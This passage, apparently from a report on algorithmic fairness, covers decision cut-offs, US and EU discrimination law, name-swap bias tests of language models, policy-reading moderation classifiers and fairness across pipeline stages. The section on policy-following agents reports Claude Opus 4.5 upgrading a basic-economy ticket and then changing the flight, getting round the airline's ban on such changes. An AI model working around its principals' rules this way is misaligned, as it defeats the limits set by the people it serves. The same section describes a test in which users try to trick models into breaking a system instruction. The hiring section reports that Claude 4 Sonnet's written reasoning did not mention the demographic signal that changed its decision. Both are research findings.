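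They applied this to 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including learned representations and the reductions method. With 50 settings for each combination, they trained 11,000 models across 11 scenarios and six datasets, mostly on US census data, for tasks such as predicting income. In each scenario they took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its cut-offs to meet equalized odds at a range of tolerances. On separate test data, this model matched or beat every other model at every tolerance, within the margin of error. This approach was also much faster, since the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

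Data-stage and training-stage fairness methods can still be useful, because they sometimes improved the scores themselves. In three of the five main census tasks, the model with the most accurate scores had used one of these methods.

Theory helps explain the finding. Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting the best possible score yields the best possible rule under equalized odds. For a real score, the extra expected loss is at most 2√2 × d, where d is the largest difference, for any group, outcome and cut-off, between the shares of people that the real score and the best possible score put above the cut-off. Modern algorithms probably come close to the best possible score on tables of census data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they acknowledge constructed counterexamples in which adjusting cut-offs is not optimal.

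Cruz and Hardt's experiments are strong evidence that, for equalized odds on tabular data, training-stage methods do not typically give the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes these methods as typically giving the best trade-off, because they optimise accuracy and fairness together.

Cut-offs can still fail in practice. Narla tested Fairlearn's tool in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm lending. It reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where selection rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points. It also did so in the other five when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on data the model had not seen in training. Cruz and Hardt had used separate data from the start. Where selection rates had differed by less than 5 points, the tool increased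 the disparity in 3 of 4 cases. A lender should choose cut-offs on separate data, leave small gaps alone, and recheck the cut-offs over time, because they can miss their target once base rates change.

### The legal argument in the United States

The legal risk depends less on the family a method belongs to than on whether it uses a new applicant's group.

| Method | Family | Needs a new applicant's group? |
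|---|---|---|
| Reweighing and relabelling | Data stage | No |
| Repairing inputs by group | Data stage | Yes |
| Reductions, penalties, search for alternative models | Training stage | No |
| Group cut-offs, calibration by group, reject option | Decision stage | Yes |

Using different cut-offs for different groups looks like disparate treatment, since two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is less clear whether a search ranking like LinkedIn's counts as such a test. In lending, Regulation B normally forbids lenders to consider these attributes at all.

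Special-purpose credit programmes used to offer lenders a way round this. The CFPB explains that a for-profit lender could draw up a written plan for people who probably would not get credit on its usual terms, and could limit the programme to applicants who shared a protected characteristic. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau has now barred for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics in this way. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October.

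Methods that use group labels only while the model is being built are easier to defend, because the finished model gives everyone with the same inputs the same answer. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the firefighter exam case, the Supreme Court objected to discarding the results, but said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to people of every race when designing it. This offers some support for such methods, because training a model resembles designing a test.

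Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that many such steps are not discrimination, so courts need not apply the demanding rules for affirmative action. On this view, an uncorrected model already reflects its designers' choices, so it is not a neutral starting point. On disparate impact, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* similarly argues that replacing a practice that harms one race and serves no legitimate need is not racial balancing, because the practice was indefensible to begin with.

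Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, are more pessimistic. They expect courts to treat much of this work as "algorithmic affirmative action", because courts had turned against formal, numerical weights for race in university admissions cases, whatever the weights' purpose. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, likewise compares adjustments based on race to a points system. Ho and Xiang see a safer basis in government-contracting cases, where courts allowed numerical remedies tied to an organisation's own past discrimination. A lender relying on those cases would need evidence that it had itself discriminated, as well as a gap in its approval rates.

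The 2023 admissions ruling strengthened the pessimists' case. As *The Goose and the Gander* recounts, the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The clause binds public bodies, and Title VI covers organisations that receive federal funds. A benefits office is therefore directly exposed to legal challenge, while the main risk for a private lender is that courts will extend the reasoning to other statutes.

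Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley argued in 2018 that training-stage correction has another weakness, because a model trained to close a gap without seeing group labels may use proxies to do it. In the lending example, it could add points for living in the south of the city, which would help 200 people in A and do nothing for the 100 members of B in the north. A court might also treat those points as an indirect preference for B. Searching for a less discriminatory model seems safer if the lender can show that the chosen model serves its purpose at least as well as the old one.

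### How the 2026 changes alter the risk

Federal lawyers now object to fairness corrections at every stage of the pipeline. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's original AI Act, arguing that a duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates equal protection. The complaint, quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, says the act would force companies to use race and sex when "building and using" models. That argument would apply to reweighing as well as group cut-offs. Colorado has since replaced the act, so the courts may never rule on the argument.

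Narrowing disparate-impact liability also weakens a defence for race-conscious steps. Under *Ricci*, an employer may take such a step to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. If the Office of Legal Counsel is right that liability covers only practices likely to reflect intentional discrimination, few employers could meet that standard. Lenders have a similar problem with loans that no longer carry federal disparate-impact liability.

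Members of majority groups have found it easier to sue since *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court ruled that they do not have to meet a higher standard of evidence than other plaintiffs. Business Law Today's *Reverse Discrimination in the Spotlight* describes the case as a bellwether.

Employers that do nothing also face risk. Creel and Rynarzewska, in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, note that private cases such as *Mobley v. Workday*, against a maker of hiring software, are continuing, and that a later administration could resume enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the June opinion complicates even the decision to keep testing for unintentional bias. Measuring a gap is still much easier to defend than applying different cut-offs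 to close it.

### Positive action in the European Union

The EU's equality directives allow member states to take positive action, which means adopting measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. The Court of Justice has set limits on positive action in cases about women in public employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. It accepted a similar rule in *Marschall* (1997) because the employer could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that favoured less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. But in *Badeck* (2000), it allowed a guarantee of interviews for qualified women.

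A fixed lower cut-off for group B resembles the rules that the court rejected, because software applies it automatically and it favours people with lower scores. LinkedIn's ranking is closer to the interview guarantee, because the recruiter still chooses whom to contact. It is uncertain how the court would treat lending. A private bank would probably need a basis in national law, because the directives give their permission to member states. The deletion rule in Article 4a of the AI Act is another obstacle to cut-offs by ethnicity, because the bank would need to know the ethnicity of every new applicant.

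A bank could argue that it is correcting an error in the score, not giving anyone a preference. That would be persuasive if people in B repaid more often than people in A with the same score. The lending example alone gives little support for this argument, because only 32 of the 76 people between B's two cut-offs would repay.

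## Language models that are given fairness and policy instructions

An employer no longer has to train a model on its own past decisions to screen job applications with software. It can give each CV to a large language model, a general-purpose system trained on vast amounts of text, with an instruction such as "Decide whether to interview this candidate, and ignore race and sex." The developer did not train the model for this employer's vacancies, so it could not compare interview rates between groups during training and penalise any gap. The employer has to test whether the instruction has the same effect as a fairness constraint.

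### Who controls which stage

The developer first filters the training text. Filtering can remove openly racist pages, but not the link between names and groups, because that link appears throughout ordinary writing.

In preference training, which comes next, the developer writes down principles, such as "do not treat people differently because of their race". People or another model compare pairs of answers and pick the one that fits the principles better, and the model is then trained to make answers like the chosen ones more likely. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a variant in which models learn the text of the company's safety policies and reason about it before answering.

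System instructions are text that the model receives ahead of each request. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) explains that the company trained its open models to prioritize system messages over the application developer's messages, and the developer's messages over the user's. Separate classifiers can also block a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user.

| Stage | The model's developer | The organisation that deploys it |
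|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training text | Decides what to remove | Has no control |
| Preference training | Writes the principles | Can train further if it has the model's weights (its internal numbers) or the developer offers this as a service |
| System instructions | May set a first layer | Writes the instructions for its own task |
| Input and output classifiers | May run its own | Can add others |
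| Use of the answer | Can forbid some uses in its terms | Decides what happens to the applicant |

Many organisations buy through a reseller and know even less about the early stages. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an Office of Management and Budget memo for US agencies that buy language models, warns that suppliers further from the developer generally have less information to give.

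### Changing only the name

Researchers usually test these models with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real US job adverts. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers had 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

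GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, returned "yes" for only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points found in an earlier field experiment at 108 large US companies. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

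Gao and colleagues suggest that preference training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and the trend's starting point is a single model.

An employer that checks only the gap between Black-named and White-named candidates can also miss how often a name changes the decision. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. It favoured the Black-named candidate in roughly 2,180 of those pairs and the White-named one in roughly 1,460, so most of the differences cancelled out and left a gap of only 3 points.

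Donald Bowen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 on real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. An instruction to make unbiased decisions removed the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates.

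The direction of bias varies with the task and the model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, describes mixed evidence from India. One study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another found no significant effect of caste, gender or region. The paper also cites a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which ties and a preference for one position in the list were about as large as the demographic effects. If a model tends to pick the first candidate, a test that always lists the White-named candidate first will make that preference look like racial bias. Testers can avoid this by running every comparison in both orders.

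### When the instruction stops working

Bowen and colleagues' success with a one-line instruction fits earlier hiring studies, but those tests gave the model little besides the application. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details a real employer would include. They varied the names on 111 IT applicants' CVs to signal race and gender, and tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

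With a simple prompt, the anti-bias instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions still in place, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and some combinations reached 15 points. Gender gaps, which favoured women, were generally smaller.

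Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the bias, but the bias was about as large after they removed that language. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the bias in the Meta test, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, and it did not mention race or gender in its written reasoning for any of them. An employer therefore can't detect this bias by reading explanations one at a time. A lender that copied such an explanation into a refusal letter might also give the applicant a false reason, which Regulation B does not allow.

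Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers replaced the names with membership of a university's alumni group, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The universities might signal more than race, though the researchers chose ones of broadly similar standing.

More recent models have the same weakness in at least one setting. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Serena A., 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 CVs in a standard Japanese format. All five favoured women, and an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. When a filter hid names, GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the time.

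Instructions can work, as they did in Bowen's mortgage test and in the simple hiring prompts. But these studies mean that an employer has to test the exact prompt it will use, and test again after changing the job description, the selection rate or the model.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a concept often corresponds to a particular direction in the space those numbers define. To find the direction for race, the researchers averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, took the difference, and rescaled it to a direction u of length 1. They then changed every activation v as the model ran:

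v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far v lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, b is 2, and the edit moves every activation to 2 along that direction, leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer of the model.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on the university test, although the researchers had found the directions using unrelated synthetic texts. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for Google's Gemma-3 12B.

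The edit treats all applicants alike and doesn't require knowing anyone's group when a decision is made, so it avoids the main legal objection to group-specific cut-offs. But, as with learned representations, other combinations of the numbers may still reveal race. In an earlier study by Nguyen and Tan, cited by Karvonen and Marks, a related method removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed. The edit also requires access to the model's weights, so an employer that uses Claude or GPT over the internet would have to rely on the developer to apply it.

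### Classifiers that read the policy

A conventional classifier for enforcing an online platform's content policy learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled under that policy, but is not given the policy itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead receives the policy with each post, reasons about both, and returns a label.

The difference between conventional and policy-reading classifiers matters most when the policy changes. Suppose a job board bans adverts that state a preferred age, then decides to allow them for acting roles. The board can update a policy-reading classifier by adding a sentence to the policy, but to update a conventional classifier it has to find the acting adverts in its training data, correct their labels, perhaps collect more examples, and retrain.

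However, the new sentence may not have the intended effect. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and checked whether the classifier now allowed the content. Qwen3-4B, a general model, allowed it in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned step by step. DynaGuard-8B, which was built to read policies, allowed it in 36%. Its accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the same rules appeared in a different order. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better. A platform should still keep a set of test posts for each edit, including some whose labels should change and some whose labels should not.

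OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. In OpenAI's own test, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard labelled 46.3% of items correctly under every policy supplied, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger model. This measure is strict because a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time, if its errors were independent. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 0.83. In an outside comparison, *PAM* (2025) reports an average of 0.81 for the smaller version across seven benchmarks.

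In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on posts from the social network Bluesky. The table shows results for a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% of which the researchers judged to break Bluesky's rules.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation (software and staff) | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
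| Gemini 3.5 with Bluesky's policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 with Bluesky's policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 with Bluesky's policy | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard with its own fixed policy | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard with Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Llama Guard is a version of Llama 4 that Meta trained on a fixed list of harms. Giving it Bluesky's policy improved its results, but it still did worse than Llama 4. None of the systems was a classifier trained on a large set of posts labelled under Bluesky's full policy, so the results do not contradict OpenAI's concession.

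Gemini's F1 is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system. Of about 27 posts that broke the rules, Gemini found 18 and Bluesky's system found three, but Gemini also flagged about 15 harmless posts, while Bluesky's system flagged none. A platform that deletes flagged posts automatically might prefer Bluesky's system, while one that sends them to human reviewers would prefer Gemini. The sample contains only about 27 violations, so each one changes recall by almost 4 percentage points.

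Majumdar and colleagues found that more detailed policy text roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged, bringing it closer to the human rate. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually agreed with each other. When one called a post rude and the other called it safe, two human judges agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time, so some of the inconsistency comes from the policy. The study did not test whether mistakes affected some groups of users more than others.

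Labelling the 4,000 posts in the full benchmark with Gemini cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents each. At that price, checking the 1.14 billion Bluesky posts the team collected over ten months would cost about $14 million. Gemma 4 can run on a platform's own computers and handled about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. OpenAI reduces the computing required by using small, fast classifiers to select which content needs the slower check, but safety reasoning still took as much as 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches.

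### Agents that follow a business policy

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as issuing a refund, and it may have to apply a policy many times in one task. If an agent follows the policy in 99% of its decisions, and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-decision task without a violation only 61% of the time.

τ-bench, a benchmark published by Shunyu Yao and colleagues in 2024, tests whether language models follow written policies in customer service. The model receives a policy for an airline or a shop, talks to a simulated customer, and can change records in a database. It passes a task if the database ends up in the correct state. GPT-4o passed fewer than half of the tasks, and its chance of passing the same shop task eight times in a row was below 25%.

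Models have improved greatly since then, but stronger models can find gaps in a policy. In November 2025 Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.5 handled a customer in an updated version of the benchmark. The airline's policy banned changes to basic-economy flights but allowed cabin upgrades, so the model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. The benchmark counted this as a failure. Anthropic presented it as creative problem-solving, though an airline might well see it as evading the rule.

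Customers may also try to talk an agent out of its instructions. In one of OpenAI's tests, a system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and users tried to trick it into saying it. Two open models from 2025, gpt-oss-120b and its smaller version, resisted 78% and 64% of the time. A bank would need a far lower failure rate before relying on instructions alone to stop unauthorised payments. Rules that a computer can check exactly are safer as code in the database or payment system.

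### Political neutrality in federal purchasing

The US government has also made political neutrality a condition for the language models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for these models. "Truth-seeking" requires them to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion; order quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

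The Office of Management and Budget turned these principles into purchasing rules in a December 2025 memo. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. For riskier uses, they can also ask about system instructions, content filters and the results of bias tests. Contracts should allow the agency to terminate them if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

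The memo sets no passing score. Its example of a bias test is a set of paired prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for the best case for stricter gun laws, then for looser ones, and compare the refusals, length and tone. This resembles a name-swap test, in which identical CVs should get the same answer, but the right result is less clear because the evidence may favour one side of a political dispute. Always treating both sides equally could then violate truth-seeking, but following the evidence could make a model look partisan.

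The Washington Post ran its own test of models on about 29 sensitive issues, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments almost every time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, but never only a right-leaning view. These figures support the administration's claim that models lean left, but they can't show whether developers intentionally made them do so, which is what the order forbids.

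The sharpest dispute was over a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft. A software trade group argued that language models produce probabilistic answers and can't guarantee accuracy, and asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts.

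The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it drops the ban on partisan judgments and requires "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Vendors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias. Formal rulemaking has yet to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

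*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports reactions to the revised clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, said the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported testing for bias but objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the clause to put political pressure on vendors, but had less room to do so.

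The softer clause does not replace the order or the memo. The Pentagon told its buyers on 20 October that compliance with both was mandatory and gave them template contract language.

These rules could also affect fairness instructions. If a benefits agency tells a model to ignore race, the instruction probably falls within the order's exception, because the agency wrote it and its staff can read it. A vendor faces more risk from a fairness principle that the developer built in during preference training, especially if the model then favours one group, as many models did in Gao and colleagues' tests.

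## What happens when constrained stages are combined

A hiring process can fail the four-fifths rule even when each of its steps passes. An employer that screens CVs with a language model usually interviews the people who pass before it hires anyone. Suppose 2,000 people from each of two groups apply. The screen passes 800 people in group A (40%) and 680 in group B (34%), an impact ratio of 0.85. Interviewers then hire 400 of the 800 from A (50%) and 289 of the 680 from B (42.5%), again a ratio of 0.85. Both ratios are above the rule's threshold of 0.8, but overall the employer has hired 20% of A's applicants and 14.45% of B's, a ratio of 0.72.

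The ratios always multiply in this way if the employer calculates each step's rates among the people who reached it. To keep the overall ratio at 0.8, two equal steps each need a ratio of at least 0.894, and five equal steps each need at least 0.956. The overall ratio can also stay above 0.8 when one step falls below it, since 0.7 followed by 1.2 gives 0.84. US employment law does not let an employer rely on the overall ratio alone. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a promotion exam, but the state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates overall. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who had failed the exam could still sue.

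An organisation needs records from every stage to make these calculations. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, describes a seven-stage process in which the agency does not record the make-up of the group it excludes, and employers do not report whom they choose. Software can make these records easier to keep. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), committees of language-model agents screen candidates and then decide whom to hire. The system records every vote, so testers can separate the gap in passing the screen from the gap in hiring afterwards.

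### When fairness carries through

Equal opportunity can survive a sequence of decisions under certain conditions, which Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, worked out for two stages. Call people "able" if they could do the job. If nobody gets hired without an interview, then in each group

P(hired | able) = P(interviewed | able) × P(hired | interviewed and able)

If both factors on the right are the same for A and B, the left side is too. More generally, if able people in B are (1 + ε) times as likely as those in A to get an interview, and (1 + δ) times as likely to be hired once interviewed, they are (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times as likely to get the job.

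The paper gives an example in which 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, equally qualified on average, compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs. Tripling the minority applicants' relative chance of an interview leads to 5 minority interviews and an expected 0.5 minority hires. Tripling their relative chance at the hiring stage instead leads to 2 minority interviews and the same expected 0.5 hires. If their chance of an interview is tripled but the interviewers then cut their relative chance of being hired to a third, the expected number of minority hires falls to 0.2, the same as with no intervention.

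The difficult condition to meet is that the screen must pass able applicants at the same rate in each group, because it may be judging something other than ability. Suppose each group has 100 able applicants, of whom 80 in A and 50 in B have a polished CV. The screen passes 90% of the polished CVs in each group and rejects all other applicants, so it satisfies equal opportunity if "qualified" means having a polished CV. Interviewers then hire two thirds of the able applicants they meet in each group. The employer therefore hires 48 of A's 100 able applicants and 30 of B's. Interviewers cannot always correct this gap, because if only two able applicants from B pass the screen, they can hire at most two.

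Equal chances at the first stage may not make a pipeline fair if later decisions depend on who else got through. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) consider a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Two equally good candidates may have the same chance of being hired, but if the company always hires one alongside a star and the other alongside weaker colleagues, only the second has a realistic chance of promotion. An audit of hiring probabilities would not detect this. They prove that unfairness of this kind can be arbitrarily large with only two stages, and that preventing it requires some coordination in how the stages are designed.

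### Repeated and competing decisions

People also apply to several organisations for the same thing. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, show that a rule that approves two groups at equal rates can produce unequal rates when people face it twice. In their example, half of group A has a 50% chance of approval and the other half is certain of it, while everyone in group B has a 75% chance. The table applies this example to two lenders that use the same rule and decide independently. The last row extends the arithmetic to a borrower who needs both approvals, for instance because neither lender will cover the full price of a house.

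| Outcome | First half of A | Second half of A | Average in A | Everyone in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by one lender | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Approved by at least one of two | 75% | 100% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| Approved by both | 25% | 100% | 62.5% | 56.25% |

The same pair of fair decisions favours B if the borrower needs one approval and A if the borrower needs two. It is debatable whether the middle row describes a real injustice. Dwork and Ilvento point out that a second chance narrows the differences between individuals, since the gap between A's two halves shrinks from 50 points to 25.

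Competition between services can do clearer harm. Suppose a job advertiser bids to reach half of qualified women and half of qualified men. A household-goods advertiser, which always outbids it, wants to reach 60% of the women and 20% of the men. The job advert then reaches only half of those who remain, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the women and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the men, although the job advertiser treated both sexes alike.

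If the job advertiser responds by bidding more for women in general, it may mostly reach women whom the other advertiser does not want. Dwork and Ilvento describe a case where the totals for men and women become equal but new mothers still rarely see the job advert. They propose that the platform choose an advertiser at random before looking at who the user is, then show its advert only if that advertiser wants to reach the user. If both advertisers are equally likely to be chosen, 25% of each sex would see the job advert. However, some slots would stay empty, which gives the platform a reason to reject the proposal.

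### How preparation steps interact

Inside a single model's pipeline, the stages are steps such as cleaning and rescaling. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, collected 37 pipelines with 69 preparation steps. They removed or replaced one step at a time, retrained the model, and compared its predictions with the original model's.

In one pipeline for German credit data, the model without any preparation steps rated women good risks 11.7 percentage points less often than men. With the pipeline's two preparation steps, it rated women good risks 0.5 points more often than men. The change came from the step that kept only the most predictive variables, not the step that compressed the variables. Keeping only the most predictive variables closed the gap by taking good ratings away from more men than women.

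Steps that resampled the data had the largest effects, and they increased bias on three of four datasets. Deleting incomplete rows also introduced bias, notably in data on the *Titanic*'s passengers, whereas filling in the missing values was fairer. Guha and colleagues' much larger study of data cleaning found that filling in missing values often made equal opportunity worse, so neither choice is a safe default.

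A step that favoured one group usually shifted the whole pipeline toward that group, so a later step can offset an earlier one. In one test, discarding records to balance the outcomes favoured men, and rescaling every input to a common range partly reversed that effect. Biswas and Rajan suggest choosing later steps with this in mind. The remedy seems fragile because a step's effect depends on the model. Two of the German credit pipelines used the same rescaling step with different learning algorithms, and the step favoured men in one and women in the other.

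### Adding a second or third fairness method

A lender might reweigh its data, train under a constraint and then adjust the decisions, hoping that the combination works better than any one step. Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tested such combinations on four datasets. They used two data-stage, four training-stage and three decision-stage methods, each alone and in every combination across stages. Including an unmodified model for comparison, this made 60 set-ups, which they scored on accuracy, F1 and nine fairness measures.

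Adding more fairness methods improved fairness on average, but not reliably. Gaps between groups were below one percentage point in 2% of cases with no method and 12% with three. In comparisons of average fairness scores, one method beat two 44% of the time, and three beat two half the time. Three methods did worse than two on accuracy or F1 in 75% of comparisons. With three methods instead of none, the average F1 score fell from 69% to 61% for the advantaged group and from 63% to 49% for the disadvantaged group, which widened the F1 gap between them from 6 points to 12.

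Gaps between groups often narrowed because results got worse for at least one group. On census income data, 13 set-ups narrowed the difference in false-negative rates between men and women, but ten of them raised the rate for at least one sex, so they missed more high earners of that sex.

Ghai and colleagues also found that replacing one method could move a combination from among the best to among the worst. One pairing of a data-stage and a training-stage method appeared most often in the top ten when followed by reject-option classification, and most often in the bottom ten when followed by equalized-odds adjustment. The second version still ranked first of all 60 on two measures, the gaps in selection rates and in false-negative rates, so a lender that cared about either gap would have been wrong to reject it.

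The order of the methods helps explain when a second one is worthwhile:

- It helps if it deals with a problem that the first leaves alone. Correcting biased labels does nothing about a cut-off that suits only one group's scores, so a lender with both problems may need two methods.
- It can make the first redundant. If the lender's last step is to approve the top-scoring 47% of each group, approval rates will be equal whatever it did to the training data. Reweighing can then change only which people are in the 47%.
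- It can undo the first by correcting a gap that has already gone. Suppose reweighing has brought approvals to 47% in both groups of the lending example, 282 people in A and 188 in B. A fixed reject-option rule then covers 40 borderline applicants from each group, half of them approved. Approving all of B's and rejecting all of A's changes the rates to 43.7% and 52%, a new gap of 8.3 points.

In *The more the merrier*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) tested pairs of fairness methods for credit scoring and found that the method applied last dominated in many of them. On simulated data, two methods that were each about 60% accurate reached 74% together, while another pair with accuracies of 61% and 82% fell to 49%. On German credit data, one pair reduced the gap in error rates between groups to 0.03, from 0.27 and 0.11 for the two methods used separately, but was only 37% accurate.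 The best pair reached 70% accuracy. A lender could match that by approving everyone, since 70% of these borrowers repaid, and would then have no gap in error rates.

Combining fairness methods also worked poorly on real patient data. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested 12 methods with seven types of model. On synthetic data, single methods reduced the equalized-odds gap by 1.8 points on average and combinations by 3.3. They then predicted strokes among 11,160 real heart patients, comparing groups defined by both race and sex. Only 22.3% of single-method runs and 26.2% of combinations reduced the gap. On average, single methods increased it by 7.2 points and combinations by 16.3.

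Some combinations worked well. Reweighing plus a group-balanced ensemble cut one model's gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 with almost no loss of performance. The test on real data was also hard, because the test patients came from different states and later years than the training patients and had twice their stroke rate. Still, the synthetic datasets had an advantage that real data lack, because the team had built each one around a known bias that a particular method was designed to correct.

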